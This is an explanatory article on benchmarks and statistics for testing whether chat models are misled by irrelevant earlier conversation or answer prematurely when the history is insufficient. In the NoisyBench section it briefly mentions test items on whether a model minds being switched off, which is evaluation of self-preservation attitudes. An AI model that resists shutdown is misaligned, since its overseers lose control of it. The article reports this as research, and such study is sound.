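# Testing whether language models give too much weight to irrelevant or insufficient conversation history

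## What does it mean to give earlier conversation too much weight?

A chat model is a language model that holds a conversation with a user. It takes the earlier conversation into account when it answers each new message, and usually it should. It gives that conversation too much weight when irrelevant earlier messages change its answer, or when it treats relevant messages as enough to answer the question when they aren't. Researchers test for both errors by controlling what comes before the last message and comparing the replies.

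### What the model has in front of it

A model retains nothing from one message to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers using its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the programmer's software sends the full conversation with every request. OpenAI describes its own models in much the same way. Both companies also offer to keep the transcript on their servers, but the earlier text still counts as input, and OpenAI bills for all of it each time.

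*Conversation history* means everything in the model's input before the current message: the user's earlier messages, the model's replies, and any stored notes about the user. A *turn* is one message by either party. The model's earlier replies stay in the history uncorrected. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, tests models on transcripts that keep their answers from every earlier turn, without marking which are right or wrong.

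The assistant messages in a conversation history need not be real replies, because Anthropic lets programmers insert messages that Claude never wrote. This lets testers write a history, put it before a fixed question, and then swap it for another. In a *paired comparison*, testers ask the same question with and without a given piece of history and compare the two results item by item.

The notes about the user are *stored user memory*, facts that consumer chat products save from earlier sessions and add to the model's input later. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves topics while the user chats and carries them into new conversations, and the feature is on by default for free accounts and for the Pro and Max plans. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps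 such as Gmail as possible sources, from which ChatGPT selects what seems relevant to a reply. The model's input can therefore include a remark that the user made months ago and has since forgotten.

### Why a model should normally use it

Users often don't repeat earlier requirements in their last message. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a laptop for travel, adds a budget of $900 and a need for Linux, turns down a suggestion, and then asks only which is better. In 50.3% of 670 commercial conversations, the user's last message left out at least one kind of requirement they had stated earlier, such as a budget or a location. The share was 44.8% in 7,463 conversations from PRISM, a public dataset. The counts come from keyword rules, so they are rough.

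They also don't show whether the missing material would have changed the answers. For *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) took 180 real conversations and had GPT-5.4 mini answer the last message twice, once with the full conversation and once with the message alone. A second model judged whether the two answers differed enough to change what the user would do, and found that they did in 44.7% of cases (95% interval 33.8% to 56.1%). The answer with the full history scored higher in 36.2% of cases and lower in 6.0%. Tannenbaum drew only one answer per condition, and a model can give two different answers to the same input, so some of the 44.7% may be due to chance. But chance alone would not make the answer with the full history score higher about six times as often as it scored lower.

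*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) found that deleting all the conversation history made answers substantially worse, even though 36.4% of the user turns in its sample of real conversations made sense on their own.

When history changes an answer, the change is a mistake only if the history gave no good reason for it. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an account of the memory system in ChatGPT, includes an example of each kind of change. In one, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash with an underwater camera. The model has a stored note of the exact camera and housing, so it makes a specific recommendation instead of giving a generic checklist. In the other, the user is back home in California and wants take-out that is still open tonight, but the model relies on a stale note about a trip and lists all-night restaurants in Singapore.

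### Two sample dialogues

Two invented conversations make the faults easier to see.

In the marathon dialogue, a user writes, "I'm running my first marathon in April. My longest run so far is 26 km. How should I spread out my training week?" The model suggests a long run on Sunday, two short runs and one at race pace. The user then writes, "Something else. I have 7 boxes with 12 jars in each. How many jars is that?" The answer is 84, whatever the earlier conversation was about. The marathon exchange is a *distractor*, meaning material in the history that should not change the correct answer to the current question. A reply of 182, which is 7 times the 26 from the training run, would show that the distractor had affected the answer. If the user had first asked about energy gels that come 18 to a box, that exchange would be a *plausible distractor*, one that resembles the question in topic,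 names or numbers. Some papers call this a hard negative.

In the colleague dialogue, the user writes, "Dana's desk was empty on Monday, and her name has gone from the rota." The model asks whether anybody explained. "No," the user replies. "She had a long meeting with our manager on Thursday, and nobody has organised a goodbye card. So did she resign, or did they dismiss her?" These details all fit both a resignation and a dismissal, so the question is *underdetermined*, meaning that two or more answers fit the history. A good reply says that there is not enough information to tell, or asks for what is missing. Either counts as *abstention*. "They dismissed her" is a *premature answer*, a definite answer given before there is enough information to determine it. If the user had added that the manager read out Dana's resignation letter, the question would be *determinable*, although the user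 still would not know why she left or where she went.

### Two standards

The marathon dialogue calls for independence. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, a study of conversations that switch from one task to another, wrote the condition in essence as

r ⊥ h | u

where r is the model's reply, h the conversation history and u the user's current message. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". In words: once you know the current message, knowing the history as well tells you nothing more about the reply. Someone trying to predict what the model will say about the jars would gain nothing by finding out whether marathons or tax returns came first.

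The condition applies only where the history is irrelevant, so it would make no sense for the laptop conversation. Taken literally, it is also too strict. If the user had mentioned a name in the marathon chat and the model later wrote "That's 84 jars, Sam", the reply would depend on the history, but harmlessly. A tester can instead check only whether the answer stays correct. The condition also does not guarantee a good answer, since a model that wrongly says 74 with or without the marathon chat satisfies it.

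In real conversations, relevant and irrelevant history are usually mixed together. Huang and colleagues describe a user who asked for code to cluster data with UMAP, a method for reducing complex data to a few dimensions, and three turns later wrote "use t-SNE instead", referring to a rival method. The model needed the earlier request to interpret this message, but it also carried over a distance setting from its UMAP code, which caused a bug in the new program. Without its earlier reply in the context, the model wrote the code correctly.

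The colleague dialogue calls for something else: confidence no higher than the evidence allows. Bayes' rule gives the limit. Put the two possibilities as odds, and then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first possibility is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

Suppose one sudden departure in five is a dismissal. The odds of dismissal to resignation then start at 1:4, a 20% probability of dismissal. An empty desk is equally likely either way, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1:4. But if offices skip the goodbye card twice as often after a dismissal, a missing card has a likelihood ratio of 2 and moves the odds to 2:4, or 1:2. The probability of dismissal rises to 33%, but resignation is still more likely.

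More clues of the same strength would raise the figure slowly. Two clues in total make the odds even, and it takes seven to pass 95%. These numbers hold only if the clues are independent, so three remarks that trace back to the same office rumour count as one clue.

A model can still give an opinion that fits these numbers, such as "Resignation seems likelier, but what you describe doesn't settle it." If its confidence matches the evidence, it will be *calibrated* over many questions, meaning that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. In a real conversation nobody knows the likelihood ratios, so a tester can more safely say that 99% is too high than that 33% is correct.

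The same arithmetic covers the marathon case, since an irrelevant history has a likelihood ratio of 1 for every possible answer. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) compared language models with this standard by attaching irrelevant passages to science, trivia and arithmetic questions. Passages from the same field as the question disturbed the models' confidence and accuracy more than passages from a quite different field, which still had some effect. This is some reason to expect the energy gels to do more harm than the training plan.

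People also fail to meet this standard. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have written about a *dilution effect*, in which useless details weaken the influence of useful ones. In the experiments in *Fooling Yourself* (2026), uninformative story-like clues often moved people's stated beliefs back to 50%, undoing the effect of earlier evidence. Using a different design, LaBella and Koehler (2004) found that people who revised their beliefs step by step largely ignored neutral evidence. Still, irrelevant material can evidently do harm by lowering confidence in a well-supported answer as well as by raising confidence in a poor one.

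### Why each test needs a partner

A model that ignored its history would pass every distractor test. It would say 84 after the marathon chat because its reply would depend only on u, which is all the formula requires. But it couldn't answer questions that depend on the history, such as how much further the race is than the user's longest run (about 16 km). So a distractor test needs to be paired with a test in which the history matters, and a model has to do well on both.

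Before today's chat models, the usual complaint was that dialogue systems ignored the conversation history. In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) damaged the history in ten ways, including deleting utterances, reordering them and shuffling their words. The systems of the time rarely responded to most of these changes. A system that barely responds to a missing utterance is unlikely to respond much to an irrelevant one, so those systems would probably have scored well if tested only with distractors.

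*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests each stored preference in a pair of situations where the user's request stays the same but the circumstances change. In one pair, the user prefers single-origin coffee poured by hand and asks what to get at a market stall. The preference should guide the answer if the user's wristband has enough credit, but not if the credit covers only the self-serve urn. One score is the rate at which a model uses the preference where it fits, minus the rate where it doesn't, so a model that always or never uses it gets zero. When eight 2026 models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71.0% to 92.0% of the scored pairs. A test containing only situations where the preference fits would have counted all of that as success.

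Within a single benchmark, models can also give history too much weight in some cases and too little in others. *When History Helps and Hurts* (Sun, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on conversations about video and audio clips. In the longer conversations, the user sometimes applied an earlier question to a new clip. Median accuracy was 79.5% when the old clip supported the same answer and 48.5% when it supported a different one. When the user instead asked about an earlier clip, median accuracy was 78.9% if the current clip offered only weak competing evidence and 19.9% if it supported a plausible different answer. In that last case, the models seem to have given the history too little weight.

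Underdetermination tests have a similar loophole, because a model that always abstained would get full marks. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) addressed it with SQuAD 2.0, the dataset from which this kind of test descends. In the original SQuAD, every question came with a paragraph that contained the answer. SQuAD 2.0 added more than 50,000 questions that the paragraph could not answer, which crowdworkers wrote so that the paragraph still contained a tempting wrong answer. For example, one question is about the name of a 1937 treaty on whaling. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which is the tempting wrong answer. About half of the test questions were still answerable, so a model that always abstained would score only 48.9 out of 100 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the right answer. The best system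 of the time scored 66.3, and people scored 89.5.

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GSM-IC, an earlier test of distraction that adds one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems. Both datasets put the question and its material in a single input. In a conversation, the irrelevant sentence may have appeared twenty turns earlier, and the model may have written it.

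## How are the answers scored?

### Changes in accuracy

The simplest score for a distractor is the change in accuracy that it causes. Suppose a tester asks a model 200 arithmetic questions, first on their own and then after the marathon chat. The model gets 150 right without the chat and 136 right with it, so its accuracy falls from 75% to 68%. There are two ways to express this:

absolute change = 68% − 75% = −7 percentage points

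relative change = −7 / 75 = −9.3%

Gupta and colleagues report the relative change in accuracy, which makes the same loss look bigger in a weaker model. On their algebra questions, a history of summarisation tasks reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy by 22.6% and GPT-4's by 7.6%. But Mistral-7B started at 21.2% and GPT-4 at 58.6%, so each lost between four and five percentage points. Mistral-7B also started below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions, so it had little real accuracy to lose.

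Measured accuracy can also fall because the scoring program can't find the answer in a reply. Gupta and colleagues asked models to put their answers between tags, then searched the replies for those tags. Even with no history, they couldn't extract an answer from 18 of GPT-3.5's 222 replies to questions about human ageing. If a distractor causes a model to stop using the requested format, its measured accuracy can drop even though its reasoning is still sound.

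### Flips and the McNemar test

A net loss of 14 right answers can involve more than 14 changed answers. In the example, 24 answers go from right to wrong and 10 go from wrong to right, so 34 answers change while accuracy falls by 7 points. Researchers call these changes *flips*, a term from *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), which compared language models with compressed copies of themselves. Accuracy usually moved by 2% or less, but the share of answers that changed could be 5% or more, and it reached 13.6% with some compression methods.

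Some testers also count a change from one wrong answer to another. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), another study of compression, counts a flip whenever the model's top choice changes. A model that answers 74 jars without the marathon chat and 182 after it has therefore flipped, although both answers are wrong and its accuracy is the same. This flip matters in a distractor test because the new wrong answer comes from the chat.

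Answers also flip when nothing relevant has changed. *Sirius-Tiamat* measures this noise by running the same uncompressed model again with the questions grouped and ordered differently. A chat model that picks its words partly at random will change its answers more often, so a tester should ask each question at least twice without the history to see how many flips to expect.

The *McNemar test* checks whether the losses outnumber the gains by more than chance would explain. If the history has no effect, the two runs are interchangeable, and each flip between right and wrong is as likely to go one way as the other. The flips then behave like coin tosses. The exact version of the test works out how often 34 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 24 to 10:

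p = 2 × [C(34,0) + C(34,1) + … + C(34,10)] / 2³⁴ = 0.024

where C(34,k) is the number of ways to get k heads in 34 tosses, and the 2 allows for an uneven split in either direction. So chance alone would produce a split like this about 2.4% of the time.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) relates the numbers of fixed and broken answers to accuracy. If f answers are fixed, b are broken and N is the number of questions, accuracy changes by (f − b)/N, which here is (10 − 24)/200, or −7 percentage points. The test leaves out the 166 questions with the same result both times, so the same 7-point loss can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many results changed. If 14 answers broke and none were fixed, p would be 0.0001. If 54 broke and 40 were fixed, p would be about 0.18, and the loss could easily be due to chance.

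A tester who treated the paired runs as two separate samples of 200 would get a p-value of about 0.12 from the original example and might conclude that the chat did no harm.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a one-sided McNemar test, which detects only drops in accuracy and would halve the p-value in the example to 0.012. That makes sense for compression, where the concern is that the model has got worse. An unrelated conversation sometimes raises accuracy, so the two-sided test is safer here. With either test, if all 200 questions follow the same marathon chat, the result applies to that chat and not to unrelated conversation in general.

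### Task-switch sensitivity

A distractor can make a model less sure of its answer without changing it. Gupta and colleagues measure this with *task-switch sensitivity*, written τ:

τ = E[ log ( P(r\*|u) / P(r\*|u,h) ) ]

As before, u is the current message and h is the history. r\* is the reply the model would give without the history. The numerator is the probability of r\* without the history, and the denominator is its probability with the history. E is the average over many questions and histories.

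Say the model gives "84" a probability of 0.9 when it sees only the question about jars, and 0.6 after the marathon chat. The fraction is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and its natural logarithm is 0.41. A positive τ means the history made the original reply less likely. If the probability had risen from 0.6 to 0.9, the result would be −0.41, and with no change it would be 0. A model that meets the independence condition has a τ of 0, but a τ of 0 doesn't prove that a model meets it, because one question at 0.41 and another at −0.41 also average to 0.

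Researchers can calculate τ without an answer key, so they can use it on real conversations where nobody has written down the right answer. But the calculation requires the model's probabilities, which is why Gupta and colleagues couldn't do it for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

τ also doesn't measure harm. Suppose the probability of r\* falls from 0.40 to 0.38 while a rival answer's rises from 0.35 to 0.50. The model now gives a different answer, but this question adds only 0.05 to the average. Conversely, τ can be large when accuracy barely changes. When Llama-2 7B answered algebra questions after a history of other algebra questions, with no switch of task, τ was 31.51. With natural logarithms, that makes the original replies tens of trillions of times less likely. Yet accuracy fell by only 1.4% in relative terms, well within the margin of error. One possible reason is that the history contained answers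 from the answer key, which may have taught the model to phrase its replies differently. Changes in phrasing can have a large effect on τ because the probability of a long reply is the product of the probabilities of all its pieces.

Gupta and colleagues also tried replacing r\* with the correct answer. This version shows whether the history made the correct answer less likely, but unlike the r\* version, it requires an answer key.

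### Precision and recall for abstention

Suppose a test of abstention has 100 answerable questions and 100 unanswerable ones, such as the one about Dana, with these results:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Unanswerable | 0 | 60 | 40 |

*Recall* is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and *precision* is the share of its abstentions that were appropriate:

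recall = 40 / 100 = 0.40

precision = 40 / (40 + 10) = 0.80

This model usually has a good reason when it abstains, but it doesn't abstain nearly often enough.

Every definite answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong, even if it happens to be true. Dana either resigned or was dismissed, so a model that guesses will sometimes be right. Checking its guess against what happened would reward luck.

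*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets for testing abstention, concentrates on recall because precision was generally high in its tests, but that may not hold for every model. In a rerun on one small model, documented on a separate page also called *AbstentionBench*, the model had a recall of 0.657 and a precision of 0.542, so nearly half of its abstentions were on questions it should have answered.

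Precision also depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. If the model in the table were given 20 unanswerable questions instead of 100, and still abstained on 40% of them, it would have 8 good abstentions and 10 bad ones. Its precision would drop from 0.80 to 0.44 with no change in its behaviour.

The usual way to combine the two is F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The model in the table has an F1 of 0.53. But a model that abstained on all 200 questions would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, so it would rank higher despite answering no questions. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by reporting both accuracy on the answerable questions and the abstention rate on the unanswerable ones. The model in the table gets 80% and 40%, and the one that always abstains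 gets 0% and 100%.

### Charging for wrong answers

Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this rewards guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and abstaining earns 0, so a model gets the best average score by never abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at most. If developers train models to do well on such tests, that training could cause some of the premature answers models give in conversations.

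Their remedy is to choose a confidence level t, tell the model about it in the question, and charge for mistakes:

right answer: +1

abstention: 0

wrong answer: −t/(1−t)

If the model has a probability c of being right and the stated confidence level is t, an answer earns c − (1−c) × t/(1−t) points on average. This is above 0 exactly when c is greater than t, so the model does best by answering only when its confidence exceeds the stated level. A mistake loses 1 point at a level of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3), and 9 points at 0.9.

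The model in the table made 70 mistakes, 10 on answerable questions and 60 on unanswerable ones. At t = 0.75 it scores

80 − 3 × 70 = −130

which is worse than the 0 for a model that never answers anything. At t = 0.5 it scores 80 − 70 = +10, which is better than 0. The break-even level is 53%, because 80 of its 150 attempts were right. Whether the model beats silence therefore depends on how costly the tester thinks a mistake is, and a score without its t means very little.

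The score also depends on whether the model knows the penalty. Answering at 60% confidence is sensible when t is 0.5 but not when t is 0.75, so if the penalty is hidden, the score partly measures whether the model guessed it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, told four models, including GPT-4o, to abstain when their confidence was below a stated level, and varied that level. The models used their confidence to decide whether to answer, which suggests that stating t in the question can work.

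### Scoring stated confidence

If a model gives its confidence as a number, the tester can score the number itself. The *Brier score* is the squared distance between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. A model that gives an event a 90% probability scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The tester averages these scores over many questions.

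The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a model gets the best average score by stating the probability it really believes. Suppose the true probability is q. The average score is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the model's answer, and the first is smallest when p equals q. In the version of the Dana example with one missing goodbye card, the probability of dismissal was 33%. An answer of 33% gets an average score of 0.22, an answer of 50% gets 0.25, and an answer of 99% gets 0.65.

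Some reasonable-looking rules don't work this way. For example, using the distance between p and y without squaring it would train a model to sound certain even when the outcome is uncertain. If the true probability were 33%, the best answer would be 0%, because the average penalty would keep falling as p moved toward the more likely outcome.

If a tester uses only a Brier score for a model's confidence in its own answers, the model could get a perfect 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence in it. So the tester has to score the answers as well. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward for correct answers combined with a Brier score, and the models improved in both accuracy and calibration. They also report that training on correctness alone often makes calibration worse, which is experimental evidence for the argument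 by Kalai and colleagues.

Two other measures isolate properties that the Brier score combines. *Expected calibration error* groups answers by stated confidence, compares the average confidence in each group with its accuracy, and averages the gaps. *AUROC* measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

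Suppose a model always says 70% and is right 70% of the time. It has no calibration error, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, because its confidence doesn't help anyone tell which answers to trust. A second model says 90% on half the questions and 50% on the rest, and is right 90% and 50% of the time. It is equally accurate and equally well calibrated, but its AUROC is about 0.74. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.17, compared with 0.21 for the first model. The distinction is useful for testing conversation history because a distractor could make a model overconfident in all its answers, or it could make the model's confidence a worse guide to which answers are right. Kumaran and colleagues point out that rescaling the confidence values can fix the first problem but leaves AUROC unchanged.

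### Model judges

A program can check whether a reply contains 84, but it can't easily determine whether a paragraph about Dana counts as an abstention. For that, testers usually use a *model judge*, a language model that grades another model's free-text answers.

Whether a reply counts as an abstention depends on the judge's instructions. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly, as any reply that refrains from answering directly. Under their prompt, a reply counts if it asks for clarification or describes several possibilities, as in "It could be either." A single answer with no caveat, such as "They dismissed her," doesn't count. An answer with sufficient caveats does, so "Probably a resignation, but what you describe doesn't settle it" should count as an abstention. The prompt doesn't specify how much hedging is sufficient, so the judge could score "They dismissed her, though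 I can't be certain" either way.

A weakness of the prompt is that it also shows the judge the official label for whether the model should abstain. It warns that the labels can be noisy, but if the judge leaned toward them, recall and precision would both look better than they are. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, reused the prompt almost unchanged, including the label, so the same problem may affect newer results. They also compared models with people, but the people chose between two buttons, "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while a judge read the models' free-text replies. It is easier to abstain by pressing a button than by volunteering it in a reply, although the models were told that information might be missing.

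Researchers check a judge by grading a sample of replies themselves and comparing the results. Kirichenko and colleagues labelled 300 replies and discussed the ones they disagreed on, then used half of the 300 to adjust the judge and the other half to test it. The judge they chose, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with them 88% of the time. It caught 83% of the real abstentions, and it was right about 86% of the replies it called abstentions. These figures imply that it mistook about 9% of ordinary answers for abstentions.

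Errors like these move scores toward the middle. If the judge makes them at the same rate for every model, a model that actually abstains on 90% of unanswerable questions will appear to abstain on about 76%, and one that abstains on 10% will appear to abstain on about 16%. The models stay in the same order, but the gap between them shrinks from 80 points to 60. A difference of a few points between two models could arise because one model's style is easier for the judge to read.

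Agreement between model judges is weaker evidence of accurate scoring than agreement with people. Xie and colleagues had three model judges grade the same replies. The judges agreed with one another 92.3% of the time on abstention and 89.4% on the correctness of answers. Agreement with human labels was 84%. The judges probably share some mistakes, and adding more judges of the same kind wouldn't remove those.

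### MultiChallenge, a test where old turns matter

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models use relevant history in 273 conversations of up to ten turns. In one, a user asks for an Italian restaurant in Chicago and mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy. He later asks for dessert recipes to make for her at home but doesn't mention the allergy again, and a good reply gives only recipes without nuts.

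That is an example of *inference memory*, which accounts for 113 of the conversations. Another 69 test whether the model keeps following an instruction from the first turn, and 41 test whether it can go back to an earlier version of a document and edit it. The other 50 test whether the model stays consistent with its own earlier replies when the user contradicts them.

For each conversation, a person writes a yes-or-no question about the final reply, such as whether any of the recipes contain nuts. The judge answers only that question and doesn't read the conversation. With these questions, judges agreed with human raters about 94% of the time. When Sirdeshmukh and colleagues instead gave judges the whole conversation and general criteria, agreement was about 36%, which is worse than random guessing. The 94% is a large improvement, but a little less impressive than it sounds. The models being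 graded failed about three-quarters of the conversations, so a judge that failed every reply would have agreed with human raters about that often.

Because the questions are narrow, a model that forgot the allergy but happened to suggest panna cotta would pass. Running the same conversation without the mention of nuts would show how often this happens, but the score doesn't include that comparison. In the consistency category, a model that always stuck to its earlier replies would also score well, even though this would be a fault if those replies were wrong. A high score therefore shows that a model can use earlier turns when it needs them, but not whether it can ignore them when it should.

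The overall score is the average of the four category scores, so each editing conversation counts nearly three times as much as each memory conversation. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept only conversations on which at least three of six leading models had failed, so the score doesn't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. The best of those six, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 41.4%.

Scores have since roughly doubled. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) describes a revision that replaced the judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro and reworked 54 tasks to make them less ambiguous. Agreement between the judge and people rose by more than 5 points. The best model at the time, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 65.67. By October 2026, GPT 6.1 Sol led the leaderboard of Scale Labs, which runs the test, with 81.95 ± 4.16, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 78.70 ± 5.30 and Muse Spark with 75.52 ± 4.05. The exact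 gain since 2025 is uncertain because the judge and tasks changed, but the gain is so large that the revision probably doesn't explain all of it.

The order of the top three is less certain. On Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* page, one model ranks above another only if the bottom of its 95% interval is above the top of the other's. GPT 6.1 Sol's interval starts at 77.79 and Muse Spark's ends at 79.57, so all three share first place under this rule. Since every model is tested on the same conversations, a McNemar test on the individual results could detect smaller differences than comparing intervals can.

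## Does unrelated earlier conversation lower accuracy?

Unrelated earlier conversation lowers accuracy in most tests, but the size of the drop varies widely with the model, the task and how closely the added material resembles the question. Much of the method for these tests comes from GSM-IC, which used a single irrelevant sentence instead of a conversation.

### GSM-IC

When Shi and colleagues built GSM-IC in 2023, they varied whether the sentence they added to each arithmetic problem was on the problem's topic, whether it shared a person's name with the problem, and whether its number was close in size to the problem's own numbers. Sentences that had more wording in common with the problem lowered accuracy more.

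Micro accuracy is the share of all the altered problems that a model gets right. Macro accuracy is the share of original problems for which it gets every altered version right. With basic prompts, macro accuracy was no more than 18%, even among problems that the models of the time could solve without the extra sentence. But a model can have low macro accuracy without failing often. If it has a 95% chance of getting each of 20 versions right, and the chances are independent, it gets all 20 right only 36% of the time.

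Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information helped, and newer models do well on GSM-IC anyway. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, stayed accurate on GSM-IC even when they reasoned at length. Researchers have since built harder versions. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used arithmetic problems generated from graphs of the steps in each calculation, which gave exact control over where the irrelevant quantities went. These distractors led models to choose the wrong steps and make more arithmetic mistakes.

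### How testers make distracting histories

Other people's chats are the most realistic source of unrelated history. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark called NoisyBench that gives each question 20 random conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with ChatGPT. For more control, a tester can take all the earlier exchanges from a single task. Gupta and colleagues put up to six exchanges from one task, such as summarising news, before a question from another. They used the answer key for the model's replies, so the model had no earlier mistakes of its own to build on.

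Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *MT-OSC*, started instead from *sharded conversations*, in which the user reveals a complete task piece by piece over several turns. They added one or two turns to each conversation. In one version, they repeated an existing turn. In another, they inserted *placebo turns*, which lengthen the conversation but carry no information about the question, such as "Um" or "Hmm". In a third, GPT-4o wrote an extra user turn that was related to the topic but unnecessary for the task.

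Lee and colleagues also wanted a plausible distractor for each question. Their retrieval datasets, in which a model answers from documents, already came with misleading passages. For reasoning and alignment questions, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write passages that looked relevant but didn't help answer the question. They then gave a model the question, the correct answer and the distractor, and asked whether the distractor altered the question. If it didn't, they checked whether it contained or implied the answer. These checks removed 2.7% of the examples. They also searched the random chats for the questions and for relevant information, and found neither.

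These checks have limits. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the models that Lee and colleagues tested, so it might misread a passage the same way when checking it as when being tested on it. A distractor can also help a model without giving away the answer. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B had to complete the sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its top choices included "love" and "football". Putting a sentence about Russians speaking Russian first shifted the top choices to words such as "Spanish" and "Spain", because it made clear what kind of answer to give.

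Generated distractors can also change what the user is asking for. The example that Singh and colleagues gave GPT-4o begins with a request to check which meeting rooms are free next week. The supposedly irrelevant turn suggests other locations or a virtual meeting. A model that then looks into virtual meetings is arguably doing what the user asked.

*Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) may also have errors in its answer key. GPT-5 wrote the dialogues, the correct answers came from the same process, and people checked a sample. In one printed example, a user asks for a table at 7 pm, mentions that a friend booked for 6 pm, and then changes the number of guests. The paper marks the model's answer of 7 pm as wrong and lists 6 pm as correct. Either the columns for the model's answer and the correct answer are swapped, or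 the key is wrong.

### Switching tasks

Gupta and colleagues tested four models on 15 combinations of earlier and final tasks. The table shows the relative change in the models' accuracy on algebra questions after six exchanges on a different task.

| Earlier task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2 7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | −10.4% ± 11.3 | −7.6% ± 4.5 | −19.3% ± 1.2 | −22.6% ± 7.3 |
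| Rating film reviews | +1.8% ± 3.8 | −9.2% ± 3.1 | −13.1% ± 4.6 | +12.2% ± 5.6 |
| Questions about tweets | −14.1% ± 11.9 | −7.6% ± 2.7 | −12.3% ± 4.4 | −8.5% ± 6.0 |

Accuracy fell in ten of the twelve cases, which is good evidence that task switches can lower accuracy. The individual figures are much less certain. GPT-3.5's loss is smaller than the margin of error after summarisation and barely larger than it after tweets. The algebra test has only 100 questions, so a few changed answers can shift these figures noticeably.

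Mistral-7B's accuracy rose after film reviews, but only to about 23.8%, which is still below chance, so the gain is weak evidence that unrelated history helps. The evidence is stronger for history from the same task. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by 16.2% ± 5.5 after other algebra questions with correct answers, presumably because the earlier exchanges worked as examples.

When the final task was rating film reviews, unrelated history made little difference. Accuracy rose in five of the twelve cases and fell in seven. Only one change was larger than 3%, a 5.3% drop for Llama-2 7B when the history was about algebra. Judging whether a review is positive may be too easy for six unrelated exchanges to disrupt.

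Gupta and colleagues tried to predict which task switches would do harm. The loss did not correlate with the typical length of replies in the earlier task. It correlated only weakly with language models' rankings of how different the tasks were from one another. The effect of a switch can also depend on the model. The film reviews hurt GPT-4 but did not affect GPT-3.5.

### NoisyBench

NoisyBench, a much larger test, asks 2,766 questions from 11 datasets, each in four settings: no distractor, random documents, random chats and a plausible distractor. Three datasets test retrieval and three test reasoning, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Two simulate customer service for a shop or an airline and require the model to use software tools. The last three, labelled alignment, cover social bias and a model's statements about itself, such as whether it minds being switched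 off.

Lee and colleagues tested seven reasoning models and found that average scores fell by between 16.1% and 29.2% with random chats. The paper's summary reports a drop of "up to 80%", but that figure is for one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with plausible distractors. No other model lost more than 44%, even with plausible distractors.

The 80% also depends on an unusual way of averaging. Lee and colleagues combined the 11 scores with the *harmonic mean*:

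harmonic mean = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the scores and n is how many there are. A very low score has a very large reciprocal, so it can dominate the result. The ordinary mean of 99 and 1 is 50, but their harmonic mean is about 2.

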